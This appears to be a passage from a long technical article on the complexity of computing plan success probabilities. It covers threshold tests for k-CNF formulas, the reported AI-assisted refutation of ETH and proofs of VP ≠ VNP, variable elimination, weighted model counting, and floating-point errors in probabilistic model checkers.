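E-MAJSAT with short clauses is in NP because one can guess the planner's choices and then run the linear-time test on the remaining formula. The proof that it is NP-hard starts with any 3-CNF formula, lets the planner control all its variables, and adds one clause (u or v) whose variables are set by chance. If the planner can satisfy the original formula, the probability of success is 3/4, and otherwise it is 0. The result also holds if the threshold is "more than half" instead of "at least half". With short clauses, the problem is therefore like deterministic planning, where checking a plan is easy but finding one is NP-complete. Akmal and Williams note that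 ordinary satisfiability solvers could in principle handle such problems. Here, too, allowing a long clause makes the problem harder, since E-MAJSAT is NP^PP-complete for 6-CNF formulas with one added clause of any length.

For about twenty years, some papers on planning and probabilistic inference asserted that MAJSAT or E-MAJSAT is just as hard when restricted to 3-CNF formulas, while others noted that the question was open. Tantau counts fifteen papers that conjectured or claimed hardness, and Williams admits to having been confused about the question. The mistake matters because a reduction from the 3-CNF version of MAJSAT does not show that a planning problem is PP-hard. It does not affect the proofs by Littman and colleagues, which start from formulas with clauses of any length.

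A related problem has two layers of chance. Some facts about the world are unknown, and a reviewer wants to know whether the plan's success probability is at least 1/2 for at least half of the ways those facts could turn out. For general formulas, this problem is complete for PP^PP, the class PP with an oracle for PP. Akmal and Williams solved it in polynomial time for 2-CNF formulas and conjectured that it can also be solved in polynomial time for k-CNF formulas for every k. Tantau proved the conjecture for any fixed number of layers.

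### Plans whose conditions depend on few random events

The formulas correspond to plans that succeed exactly when every condition on a list holds, with each condition depending on at most k coin tosses. A condition can take any form, not just an "or" statement, because any condition on k tosses can be written as a k-CNF formula. For instance, "at least two of the deliveries a, b and c arrive" becomes (a or b) and (a or c) and (b or c). For such plans, testing whether the success probability is at least θ takes linear time.

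For plans, the reason is that the probabilities of conditions that depend on separate events multiply, so a plan with many such conditions soon falls below any fixed threshold. If a plan with a long list of conditions still passes, most of them must depend on the same few events, and a reviewer can go through the ways those events could turn out.

The same applies to a limit on harm if any one of several hazards is enough to cause harm, because avoiding harm then means avoiding every hazard, which is again a list of conditions that must all hold. If a plan instead succeeds when any one of several routes works, it fails only when every route fails, so the list of conditions that must all hold describes failure. The test for "more than θ" is then always easy, while the test for "at least θ" can be hard.

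The limit k applies to all the tosses that affect a condition over the whole plan. The sand castle plan dig, dig, build has only one condition, that the castle stands at the end, but this condition depends on every toss. In a hundred-step plan where each step builds on the last, the final condition may depend on hundreds of tosses. Adding a variable for each intermediate result would make the clauses short, but it would also make the threshold exponentially small.

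The theorem is also restricted to fair coins. A condition that depends on three fair tosses and can fail does so with probability at least 1/8, so no plan with such a condition can reach a success probability of 0.99. Real plans depend on events that rarely go wrong. Seven fair tosses can produce an event of probability 1/128, but a condition that fails only if two such events both occur then depends on fourteen tosses. The theorem still applies if the number of tosses per event is fixed, but the constants become even larger.

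Using biased probabilities directly doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each condition has a main part and a backup, each failing 1% of the time, so the condition fails with probability 1/10,000. It then takes 6,932 separate conditions to push the success probability below 1/2. With fewer, the algorithm would have to try the settings of thousands of variables. Akmal and Williams left open how hard the weighted version of the problem is.

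For plans of moderate size, an exact count may be more practical than the linear-time test. *New Algorithms for #2-SAT and #3-SAT* (Peng, Sheng and Xiao, 2025) gives algorithms for weighted counting, which can handle biased events. Ignoring polynomial factors, they take time at most 1.1082^m for 2-CNF formulas with m clauses and 1.4423^m for 3-CNF formulas. For 100 clauses, these bounds are about 29,000 and 8 × 10^15, respectively. Both bounds grow exponentially, but these values are far below the 10^118 in the analysis of the linear-time algorithm.

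## What the hardness results assume and what has been proved outright

Littman and colleagues proved, without any assumption, that plan evaluation is PP-complete, which means that it is in PP and at least as hard as every other problem in PP. Concluding that it has no polynomial-time method requires assuming that PP contains problems outside P, which nobody has proved. Most other hardness results for plans, deadlines and budgets also depend on unproved assumptions. A few related problems are provably hard without any assumption, and one popular assumption was found to be false in October 2026.

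### What a fast method would make possible

Anyone with a polynomial-time method for plan evaluation could use it to factor large numbers efficiently. Online encryption depends on the difficulty of factoring, as Konstantin Kakaes notes in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

A number can be factored by repeatedly asking whether a plan's success probability is above zero. For example, a plan can toss six coins to choose two three-digit binary numbers, and succeed if their product is 15. Two of the 64 outcomes succeed, 3 × 5 and 5 × 3. If the first digit of the first number is fixed as 1, the success probability is still above zero, because 5 is 101 in binary. If the second digit is also fixed as 1, the first number has to be 6 or 7 and the success probability is zero, so the second digit must be 0. A third question shows that the last digit is 1, so the first factor is 5. For an encryption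 key that is the product of two primes with 1,024 binary digits each, the same procedure takes about 1,024 questions.

This works for every problem in NP, so a fast method for plan evaluation would make P equal to NP. The whole polynomial hierarchy would then collapse into P, one level at a time. An example is the earlier question of whether some design has a working repair for every fault. If P equals NP, a program can quickly decide whether a given fault in a given design has a repair. Whether a design has a fault without a repair is then an NP question, which a program can also decide quickly. Whether there is a design without such a fault then becomes an NP question too, so a program can decide it quickly as well.

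If P differs from NP, plan evaluation is hard. It might still be hard if P equals NP, because nobody knows how to turn a fast method for finding a solution into a fast method for counting solutions. Assuming that plan evaluation is hard is therefore safer than assuming that P differs from NP.

A proof that plan evaluation has no polynomial-time method would also be a breakthrough. Because PP lies inside PSPACE, such a proof would show that P differs from PSPACE, which nobody has proved.

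### Planning problems that are provably hard

One planning problem in the earlier sections has an unconditional lower bound. Littman showed that deciding whether any plan, of any size or running time, is good enough is EXP-complete in succinct domains. Since P differs from EXP, this problem has no polynomial-time method. The same is true of deciding whether any strategy keeps to a budget in a process with cycles.

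The proof that P differs from EXP uses diagonalization. It constructs a program that reads another program's text, runs that other program on the same text for an exponential number of steps, and then gives the opposite answer. The constructed program takes exponential time, and every polynomial-time program disagrees with it when the input is a long enough version of the polynomial-time program's own text.

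This argument doesn't carry over directly to PP, because it requires a program with enough time to run every polynomial-time program, and a PP program has only polynomial time.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even if P differs from NP, NP-complete problems might take only slightly more than polynomial time. For a formula with n = 1,000 variables, a method that takes n^(log n) steps needs about 10^30 of them, while trying all assignments takes about 10^301. To derive more definite running times, theorists used a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. According to ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for 3-CNF formulas, needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

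ETH is false. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that one of its models had refuted it. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the next day. An internal Claude model had found the core of that algorithm on October 16 without human input. Both refutations come with Lean proofs, in which a computer checks every step.

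In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. For any fixed clause length k and a k-CNF formula with n variables, it is at most a polynomial in the length of the formula times

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

for some constant C. The Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound that also refutes ETH. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali have since written simpler proofs. Impagliazzo and Paturi are themselves studying OpenAI's proof together with Ryan Williams, one of the discoverers of the linear-time threshold test for k-CNF formulas.

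ETH fails because the factor after n in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, but it shrinks extremely slowly:

| Number of variables n | log log n / √(log n) |
|---|---|
| 2^16 (65,536) | 1 |
| 2^64 | 0.75 |
| 2^256 | 0.5 |
| 2^1024 | 0.31 |

The constant C delays any saving further. Using the paper's parameters, Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that the algorithm tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 decimal digits. No computer could store a formula of that size. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, a standard method in practical satisfiability solvers.

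The algorithm is also far from polynomial. For n = 2^256 and C = 1, its running time written as a power of 2 has an exponent of 2^255, compared with 2,560 for a method that takes n^10 steps.

### Counting solutions after the refutation

For success probabilities, the more relevant assumption is the counting version of ETH, which says that counting the satisfying assignments of a 3-CNF formula takes exponential time. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would not by itself refute this assumption, since deciding can be much easier than counting, as it is for 2-CNF formulas. A fast counting algorithm would also decide 3-SAT, because a formula is satisfiable exactly when the count is above zero.

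The new algorithms also disprove the counting version of ETH. OpenAI's counts the satisfying assignments of k-CNF formulas for every fixed k, and Anthropic's counts those of 3-CNF formulas.

This means that the exact success probability can now be computed in subexponential time for plans that succeed when every condition on a list holds, if each condition depends on at most k fair coin tosses. For large enough formulas, this is faster than the counting algorithms of Peng and colleagues, which take exponential time. The result is consistent with the proof that computing the exact probability is #P-hard, since a #P-hard problem may have a subexponential algorithm.

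For long plans, the algorithm may be no faster, even in theory, than keeping running totals for all states. As before, a plan of 100 steps in a domain with 30 variables may need 30,000 coin tosses, and its translation into a formula then has about 33,000 variables. Even an algorithm that took only 2^(n/50) steps on a formula with n variables would need about 2^660 steps. Keeping running totals takes at most 2^60 multiplications per plan step, which is far less work but still impractical.

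Faster 3-SAT algorithms don't help with deadlines for tasks in sequence either. Fortnow explains that the best methods for the subset sum problem still take about 2^(n/2) steps, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. These methods reach that running time by splitting the numbers into two halves, and the same approach can compute deadline probabilities. For the four repairs of 2, 3, 5 and 6 hours, the first two can take 0, 2, 3 or 5 hours in total, and the last two 0, 5, 6 or 11. Within an 8-hour limit, totals of 0 and 2 each combine with three totals from the other half, 3 combines with two, and 5 with one. This gives nine of the 16 combinations, as before. For fifty tasks, a computer has to sort two lists of about 34 million totals instead of going through 2^50 combinations.

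Results that theorists derived from ETH have lost their justification, though they may still be true. For example, ETH implied that trying every group of k people is essentially the best way to find k mutual friends, and the refutation doesn't provide a better method. The refutation doesn't affect the completeness results for planning, which never depended on ETH.

### Formulas for the success probability

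A reviewer whose estimates may change would like a formula for a plan's success probability, with the probabilities of the individual events as inputs. If a dig on the beach makes a moat with probability d, the plan dig, dig, build succeeds with probability

1/2 − (1 − d)²/4

which gives 7/16 for d = 1/2 and 7/18 for d = 1/3. An arithmetic circuit is a formula of this kind. It combines inputs and constants by addition and multiplication, and it can use an intermediate result as often as needed. (Subtraction is addition after multiplying by −1.) The size of the circuit is the number of operations.

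The success probability always starts out as a long sum. Suppose x, y and z are true with probabilities p, q and r. The probability that (x or y) and (x or z) holds is a sum of five products, one for each satisfying assignment. In this case there is a shortcut:

p + (1 − p) × q × r

With all three probabilities at 1/2, this gives 5/8. The question is whether there is always a shortcut of moderate size.

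In 1979 Valiant put this question in terms of two classes of polynomials. VP contains the families of polynomials whose number of variables, degree and arithmetic circuit size all grow at most polynomially. VNP contains the sums of such polynomials over all 0-or-1 settings of some of their variables. Such a sum can have exponentially many terms, though a small circuit computes each one. Valiant conjectured that VP and VNP are different, which means that some of these sums have no arithmetic circuits of polynomial size.

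On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof by Claude that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released another later that day. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Lean has certified both proofs to a standard well above a journal's.

Both proofs concern the permanent, a function of a square table of numbers. To compute it, one takes every set of entries with exactly one in each row and each column, multiplies the entries in each set, and adds up the products. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant, ad − bc, differs only in its signs, yet it has polynomial-size circuits. One reason is that subtracting one row from another doesn't change the determinant, so a program can simplify the table step by step. The same operation can change the permanent. If all four entries are 1, subtracting the first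 row from the second changes the permanent from 2 to 0.

Valiant had shown that the permanent is complete for VNP over the real numbers, so VP ≠ VNP means that it has no polynomial-size circuits. Fortnow gives Anthropic's lower bound for a table with n rows and n columns. Any arithmetic circuit for its permanent needs at least

2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

operations for some constant c > 0. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Anthropic's bound can also be written as n^(c × (log n)^(1/3)), which shows that it grows only a little faster than a polynomial. If c were 1, it would reach n² at n = 256 and n³ at about 134 million. The best known circuits need about 2^n operations, so the true size could be anywhere in a very wide range.

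### A plan without a short formula

The theorem has a consequence for plans. What follows is a derivation from it and not a quoted result.

Suppose n robots share n charging docks. Each robot sends a request to every dock, and each of the n × n requests arrives independently with its own probability. The plan succeeds if exactly one request from each robot arrives and each dock receives exactly one. In a table with a row for each robot, a column for each dock, and a 1 for each request that arrives and a 0 for each that doesn't, the plan succeeds when every row and column contains a single 1. Such a table is called a permutation matrix.

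For n = 2, let the first robot's messages to docks 1 and 2 arrive with probabilities a and b, and the second robot's with probabilities c and d. Two of the 16 outcomes are successes. In one, only the messages with probabilities a and d arrive, and in the other, only those with b and c. The success probability is therefore

a × d × (1 − b) × (1 − c) + b × c × (1 − a) × (1 − d)

Multiplying this out gives

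(ad + bc) − (abc + abd + acd + bcd) + 2abcd

For example, if a = 0.9, b = 0.1, c = 0.2 and d = 0.8, the three parts are 0.74, 0.25 and 0.0288, and the success probability is 0.74 − 0.25 + 0.0288 = 0.5188.

The lowest-degree part, ad + bc, is the permanent of the table of probabilities, and the same holds for every n. Each way of matching robots with docks contributes the product of n arrival probabilities, multiplied by a factor of the form (1 − p) for every message that must not arrive. Taking the 1 from each of these factors leaves the product of the n arrival probabilities, and any other choice gives a term of higher degree. The sum of these products over all matchings is the permanent.

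The last step is to show that a small circuit for the success probability would give a small circuit for its lowest-degree part. The new circuit stores each intermediate result of the original as n + 1 separate parts, one for each degree from 0 to n. It leaves out higher degrees because they can't contribute to the permanent. To add two results, it adds the parts of equal degree. To multiply them, it gets the part of degree 2, for instance, by multiplying degree 0 by degree 2, degree 1 by degree 1, and degree 2 by degree 0, and adding the products.

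In the example with two robots, (1 − b) × (1 − c) expands to 1 − b − c + bc. When this is multiplied by a × d, the only term of degree 2 is ad. In the same way, the only term of degree 2 in the other half of the formula is bc. The sum of these two terms, ad + bc, is the permanent.

Each old operation becomes at most (n + 1)² new ones. If the success probability had polynomial-size circuits, the permanent would have them too, which contradicts the theorem. So no polynomial-size arithmetic circuit computes the success probability of this plan for all values of the message probabilities. Allowing division doesn't help, because Volker Strassen's method removes divisions from a circuit for such a polynomial with only a polynomial increase in size.

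The plan has no loops or choices, and once the messages have been sent, anyone can check in about n² steps whether it succeeded. For 30 robots there are 900 messages, but about 2.7 × 10^32 ways to match robots with docks.

### Programs that work with digits

A reviewer normally has particular numbers and doesn't need one formula for all cases. If every message arrives with the same probability p, for instance, the success probability is the number of matchings times p^n × (1 − p)^(n² − n). More generally, a program can read the binary digits of its inputs, compare numbers and choose its next step based on the result. An arithmetic circuit can do none of this, so the theorem does not rule out a polynomial-time program for the robots' plan.

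Such a program would still be a major surprise, because computing the permanent is #P-complete even for tables of zeros and ones, and the exact success probability is at least as hard to compute. Suppose each message arrives with probability either 0 or 1/2, and let m be the number of messages with probability 1/2. The success probability is then 1/2^m times the permanent of a table with a 1 for each of those messages and a 0 for every other. With two robots and m = 4, it is 2/16. For programs, therefore, computing the exact success probability has been shown to be hard only on the assumption that #P is hard. Quanta Magazine's summary, that the new proofs make it impossible to compute the permanent in polynomial time, is correct for arithmetic circuits but unproved for programs.

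Fortnow explains that VP ≠ VNP doesn't settle even a limited version of the question for ordinary circuits, which work with true and false. Ordinary circuits may be much more powerful than arithmetic ones, and some questions about arithmetic circuits are easier to answer. A program can test whether an arithmetic circuit in VP always gives zero by inserting random numbers, because a polynomial of moderate degree that isn't zero everywhere is zero at only a small share of points. Random tests don't work for logical formulas, because a formula may be true for only one assignment in a billion.

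P versus NP therefore remains open. In early December 2026, Fortnow told readers of Computational Complexity not to expect AI to settle it soon. Aaronson is less sure, and wonders whether a proof might come within weeks or months. The refutation of ETH lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and the proofs of VP ≠ VNP raised it to 96%.

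## Which success probabilities can be computed exactly

The hardness results concern the worst case, and many plans are much easier. A plan's success probability is easy to compute exactly if the plan can reach only a few states, if it involves only a few random events, or if each event depends mainly on its immediate neighbours. Even without these features, a counting program sometimes finds enough repetition in the problem to finish.

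### Few states

The running totals for the sand castle worked forwards from the starting state. The same calculation also works backwards from the goal. Let V_k(s) be the probability of success from state s with k steps of the plan left. With no steps left, it is 1 in a goal state and 0 in any other. Otherwise

V_k(s) = sum over all s′ of t(s, a, s′) × V_(k−1)(s′)

where a is the plan's next action. For dig, dig, build this gives:

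| Steps left | Next action | Neither | Moat only | Castle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | build | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | dig | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | dig | 7/16 | 1/2 | 1 |

The 7/16 in the bottom row is the plan's success probability. The rest of the table is useful once the plan is under way. For example, if the first dig fails, the chance of success drops to 3/8.

If the planner can choose the action, taking the larger value at each entry gives the best plan. Over three steps on the beach, the best value is 37/64, or about 0.578, and building is the better choice in every reachable state. So no three-step branching plan has a higher probability of success than building three times.

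The work is proportional to the number of states times the number of outcomes per action times the number of steps. A million states with ten outcomes each and 100 steps take a billion multiplications, which a computer can do in seconds. Only the states the plan can reach count. A domain with 30 variables has about a billion states, but a fixed plan with 12 coin tosses can be in at most 4,096 of them at any step.

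A plan with a loop has no fixed number of steps left, so it needs equations. Suppose someone repeats dig, build until the castle stands, and after each failed attempt the tide ends the project with probability 1/3. Let x be the success probability at the start of a round without a moat, and y the same with a moat. Then

x = 1/2 × y + 1/2 × (1/4 + 3/4 × 2/3 × x)

y = 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 × (1/2 × x + 1/2 × y)

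and the solution is x = 17/26 and y = 19/26. The project succeeds with probability 0.654, compared with 1/2 for someone who never digs.

Before solving the equations, one has to find the states that can't lead to the goal and set their values to 0. Otherwise, a state that only leads back to itself would give the equation x = x, which any number solves. Solving n equations the standard way takes about n³/3 multiplications. This is easy for a thousand states, but a million states would take about 3 × 10^17 multiplications. Large models usually have few outcomes per state, which reduces the work, but most tools switch to repeated approximation at that size.

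### Few random events

If a plan's success depends on k random events and everything else is determined by them, one can run the plan for all 2^k combinations and add up the probabilities of the combinations in which it succeeds. The events can have any probabilities, and the number of variables in the domain has little effect on the running time. At a microsecond per run, 20 events take one second, 30 take 18 minutes and 40 take nearly two weeks.

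When failures are rare, one can compute a narrow interval guaranteed to contain a plan's exact probability of success without running every case. Suppose a plan relies on 100 components that each fail independently with probability 0.01. There are 2^100 combinations of working and failed components, but only about 79 million of them have five failures or fewer, and these have a total probability of 0.9995. Running the plan on just those combinations gives a lower bound if one assumes that it fails in all the others, and an upper bound if one assumes that it succeeds in them. The two bounds are about 0.0005 apart.

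### Weak dependence

Suppose a delivery passes through 30 stages, each of which is on time or late. The first stage is late with probability 0.05. Each later stage is late with probability 0.05 if the previous stage was on time, and with probability 0.5 if the previous stage was late. The plan fails if two stages in a row are late.

There are 2^30 combinations, about 1.07 billion. But what happens next depends only on whether the plan has already failed and whether the latest stage was late, so a table with three entries is enough:

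| After stage | Latest on time | Latest late | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9275 | 0.0475 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.9049 | 0.0464 | 0.0488 |
| ... | ... | ... | ... |
| 30 | 0.4648 | 0.0238 | 0.5114 |

The plan succeeds with probability 0.489. Each update takes four multiplications, so the whole calculation takes 120.

Variable elimination extends this method to other patterns of dependence:

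1. Write the model as small tables. Each gives the probabilities of one variable for every setting of the variables that it directly depends on. Conditions for success become tables of ones and zeros.
2. Choose a variable, multiply all the tables that mention it, and add up the results for its two values. This leaves a new table without that variable.
3. Repeat until a single number remains.

The order of elimination can make an enormous difference. Suppose 30 tasks all depend on the weather, which is good with probability 0.8. Each task succeeds with probability 0.99 in good weather and 0.9 in bad weather, and the plan needs all of them. Eliminating the weather first creates a table over all 30 tasks, with a billion entries. Eliminating the tasks first creates 30 tables with two entries each, and the result is

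0.8 × 0.99^30 + 0.2 × 0.9^30 ≈ 0.600

Ignoring the shared weather would be a serious mistake here. Each task succeeds with probability 0.972 on average, and 0.972^30 is only 0.427.

Treewidth measures how large the tables have to become. The width of an elimination order is the largest number of other variables in the combined table when a variable is eliminated. The treewidth w is the smallest width that any order can achieve. With the best order, eliminating n variables takes roughly n × 2^(w+1) steps. Both the delivery chain and the weather example have treewidth 1. A 30-by-30 grid of variables, each linked to its neighbours, has treewidth 30, and n variables that all interact directly have treewidth n − 1. *gDMC* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent definition, which arranges overlapping groups of variables in a tree and subtracts one from the size of the largest group.

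Finding the best elimination order is NP-hard, but simple rules of thumb, such as always eliminating the variable with the fewest neighbours, often give a good one.

The natural order for eliminating a plan's variables is step by step, but another order sometimes takes less computation. For example, a five-step plan might succeed if all 1,000 machines in a row work at the end, where each machine's condition depends on its own condition and its left neighbour's one step earlier. Eliminating the variables step by step may require a table over 1,000 variables, but eliminating them machine by machine along the row never requires a table over more than seven. This takes 5,000 eliminations with at most 128 table entries each, although the domain has 2^1000 states.

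### Model counting and compiled formulas

When no simple pattern is visible, one can write the plan's success as a formula and give it to a model counter. Each random event becomes a variable weighted by its probability. The facts at each step also become variables, but they get weight 1 whether true or false because they follow from the random events. The weighted count of the satisfying assignments is the plan's success probability.

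Fichte and Hecher (2025), in *The Model Counting Competitions 2021–2023*, give a small example:

(a or b) and (c or d)

The variables are true with probabilities 0.75, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6. Adding up the weights of the nine satisfying assignments gives 0.759. Multiplying the probabilities of the two clauses is quicker, and it works because they share no variables. The first clause holds with probability 1 − 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.825 and the second with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.92, and the product is again 0.759.

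Most exact counters look for such shortcuts all the time. Xu and colleagues describe the usual procedure:

1. Set every variable whose value the clauses force, and simplify.
2. If the remaining formula is already in memory, use the stored count.
3. If it falls into parts with no shared variables, count each part and multiply.
4. Otherwise choose a variable, count once with it true and once with it false, and add.

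Storing counts makes the method efficient on the delivery example, because two histories that match at the latest stage leave the same problem for the remaining stages. With a suitable order of variables, a counter solves each such problem once, so it performs the short calculation without being given the chain structure.

A knowledge compiler runs the same search but also records it as a new formula, usually in deterministic decomposable negation normal form (d-DNNF). *Numerical Considerations in Weighted Model Counting* (Bryant, 2025) defines this form by three conditions: negation applies only to single variables, the two sides of every "and" share no variables, and the two sides of every "or" can't both be true. If each variable's two weights add up to 1, as probabilities do, replacing every "and" with multiplication and every "or" with addition then gives the formula's probability.

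The formula (x or y) and (x or z) breaks the second and third conditions, because x appears on both sides of the "and", and x and y can both be true. With all probabilities at 1/2, multiplying and adding would give 1 × 1 = 1 instead of 5/8. An equivalent d-DNNF is

x or (not x and y and z)

which gives 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8. For the sand castle plan dig, dig, build, let d1 and d2 mean that the digs work, b that building works with a moat, and c that it works without one. The plan succeeds if

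((d1 or (not d1 and d2)) and b) or (not d1 and not d2 and c)

and this gives 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 7/16.

A compiled formula is most useful when the probabilities are uncertain. Compiling may take hours, but each later evaluation takes a number of operations proportional to the compiled formula's size. A reviewer can try a hundred sets of estimates, or assume that a certain part has failed, without recompiling.

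Binary decision diagrams are an older compiled form. They test one variable after another and merge branches when the result depends on the remaining variables in the same way. For the condition "at least 20 of 30 deliveries arrive", the diagram has 220 tests, although about 53 million combinations satisfy the condition. It can be this small because only the numbers of deliveries that have arrived and failed so far matter at each test. Bryant notes that such diagrams translate directly into d-DNNF.

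However, the compiled formula may be exponentially larger than the original, so the hard part of counting is now the compilation.

### Planners that count

Some programs that search for plans also use exact counting. Stephen Majercik and Michael Littman's MAXPLAN (1998) turned planning problems into E-MAJSAT, where the planner sets some variables and the rest are random. The program branched on the variables much as a model counter does. It took the larger of the two branches' values for a variable the planner sets and their weighted average for a random variable, and it stored the results for reuse.

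Jinbo Huang's ComPlan (2006) compiled the planning problem into d-DNNF once, before the search. It could then evaluate a complete plan quickly and use the same compiled formula to compute upper bounds on the success probability of incomplete plans. These bounds in effect assumed that the planner could make the remaining choices after seeing some of the chance outcomes, which cannot lower the probability of success.

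For example, with the formula (x1 or not x2) and (not x1 or x3), a planner that controls x1 and has to set it first succeeds with probability 1/2. If it could see x2 and x3 beforehand, it would fail only when x2 is true and x3 is false, so the upper bound is 3/4. This is below a threshold of 0.8, so a search like ComPlan's could abandon the branch at once. Both planners dealt with plans that fix all actions in advance.

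### What an exact answer requires

Writing a probability exactly as a fraction can take many digits. Multiplying 100 probabilities of ten binary digits each can give a number with 1,000 binary digits. Littman and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for descriptions that can produce transition probabilities with exponentially many digits. If the transition probabilities have polynomially many digits and the horizon is polynomial, the success probability also has polynomially many digits. The same is true of the solution to a system of polynomially many linear equations.

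An exact probability can take a lot of memory even when its number of digits is polynomial. Bryant reports calculations in which the two inputs and the result of a single addition took up more than a gigabyte. Most programs therefore use floating-point numbers, which keep about 16 significant digits and an exponent of limited range.

In a long plan, a single sequence of outcomes can be too improbable for the standard double-precision format to represent. The smallest positive number in that format is about 5 × 10^−324, while a particular sequence of 1,100 fair coin tosses has a probability of about 10^−331. A program that computed the probability of each such sequence separately would round every one to zero, and so calculate the plan's probability of success as zero.

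Bryant tested 1,000 combinations of formulas and random weights with standard floating-point numbers. The calculation failed in 628 of them because a value became too large or too small to represent. Adding a separate 64-bit exponent prevented these failures. Bryant also proved that rounding errors stay small when no weight is negative and the formula has the form that counters usually produce. Even with ten million variables, at least eight significant digits are correct. Probabilities are never negative, so a reviewer can rely on this guarantee unless the result is extremely close to the threshold.

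### Wrong answers from model checkers

Probabilistic model checkers compute such probabilities for models with many states, often with loops. PRISM and Storm are two of the best known. On large models they rarely solve the equations directly and usually use value iteration instead. This method starts with the value 0 for every state outside the goal and applies the equations repeatedly, so the values rise towards the true probabilities.

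The difficulty is knowing when to stop iterating. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Hartmanns, 2021) reports that for about a decade the tools stopped when the values had changed by less than a small amount in the latest round. Haddad and Monmege showed in 2014 that the result can then be off by much more than this amount.

Value iteration can stop far from the true success probability, even on a single loop. Suppose a machine reaches its goal in each round with probability one in ten million, breaks permanently with the same probability, and otherwise tries again. Its true success probability is 1/2. Value iteration starts at 0 and moves to 0.0000001 in the first round. If it stops when the absolute change falls below one in a million, it stops there and returns almost zero. Applying the same threshold to the relative change gives a better answer, but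 still only about 0.083.

Interval iteration fixes the stopping rule by adding a second set of values that start at 1 and fall. The true probability always lies between the two, so the program can stop when they are close together. If the planner has choices, the program must first merge groups of states in which a plan could loop forever, because otherwise the upper values might never fall. Slow cases remain slow, however. The machine in the example needs about 69 million rounds before the gap is below one in a million, and Hartmanns mentions a benchmark with only 41 states that takes seven million rounds.

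*Sound Value Iteration* (2018) gives another safe method, which also tracks the probability that a run is still undecided. After one round of the example, the machine has succeeded with probability 0.0000001 and is undecided with probability 0.9999998. Every undecided run is back where it started, so one round is enough to compute the success probability as 0.0000001 / (1 − 0.9999998) = 1/2.

Rounding can still spoil a sound method. Hartmanns built a model with just five states, based on an earlier example by Wimmer and colleagues, in which the probability of reaching the goal is

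1/2 + 10^−18

and asked three tools whether it is at most 1/2. The correct answer is no. PRISM 4.7 said yes in its default setting, and with interval iteration its answer depended on the chosen tolerance. Storm 1.6.4 said yes by default and also when asked for a sound method. The third tool, Hartmanns's own mcsta, got it wrong with interval iteration too. The extra 10^−18 is too small for a floating-point number near 1/2, so it disappears. PRISM and Storm both answered correctly when they calculated with exact fractions, but Hartmanns notes that this works only for relatively small models.

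A difference of 10^−18 is too small to justify rejecting a real plan. But the example has the same structure as the hard instances in the PP-completeness proof, where a single branch out of 2^N can determine the answer.

Hartmanns fixes this by rounding every lower value down and every upper value up. The true probability then stays inside the interval, and if the interval includes the threshold, the tool can report "unknown". All the versions with safe rounding reported "unknown" on the example. How much safe rounding slows the program depends on the processor and the programming. Switching the rounding direction for every state can slow it badly, but updating all the lower values first and then all the upper ones almost eliminates the slowdown.

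Counting programs can also be wrong because they contain bugs. In *count-catcher*, Fichte and Szeider (2026) address this by checking a certificate for each count. The certificate consists of a circuit, derived from the counter's search, that meets the "and" and "or" conditions of d-DNNF, and a proof that the circuit is equivalent to the formula. A program proved correct in Lean checks both and turns the count into a theorem. Fichte and Szeider found that an older, unverified checker had accepted the wrong count for 7 of 91 certificates, an error they fixed with a one-line correction.

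### How far the tools reach

The Model Counting Competition gives each program one hour and 32 gigabytes of memory per formula. Fichte and Hecher report that in 2023 the best program, SharpSAT-TD, solved 82 of 100 formulas in the unweighted track and 75 of 100 in the weighted track. The organisers had left out formulas that an old counter could solve within a minute.

A typical solved formula in the 2023 unweighted track had 3,754 variables and 18,764 clauses, and the largest had more than 158,000 variables. But size is a poor predictor of difficulty. In 2022, the median number of variables was 759 for solved formulas and 729 for unsolved ones.

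Treewidth is a somewhat better guide. In 2023, the median upper bound on treewidth was 67 for solved formulas and 172 for unsolved ones. Plain variable elimination at treewidth 67 would need tables with about 10^20 entries, so the counters must be relying heavily on forced values and stored results. Low treewidth is enough to guarantee an exact answer, but it isn't necessary.

It is unclear what these figures mean for plans. The 2023 collection included 56 formulas from robot planning and 191 about the reliability of power grids. But nobody had submitted new weighted formulas, so the organisers gave existing ones random weights, and real failure probabilities may give different results.

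The programs have improved since then. In *Engineering an Efficient Probabilistic Exact Model Counter*, Soos and Meel (2025) tested their counter Ganak2 on 1,600 formulas from earlier competitions. It solved 1,121 within an hour, compared with 1,032 for the best previous program. "Probabilistic exact" means that the program returns the exact count with at least a chosen probability, so there is a small chance that the answer is wrong. Meel, Sharma and colleagues explain this for the original version in *The Secrets of GANAK*.

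Counts can also be fully proved at a similar scale. Fichte and Szeider proved the counts for 96 of 180 formulas from the 2022 competition. They also proved that there are 108,776,032,459,082,956,800 Latin squares of order 8, which are 8-by-8 grids where each of eight symbols appears once in every row and column. The certificates for this proof took up about eight terabytes.

Xu and colleagues achieve a speed-up nearly proportional to the number of machines by letting idle machines take over work from busy ones. But if every additional variable doubles the work, 1,024 machines can handle only ten more variables than one machine in the same time.

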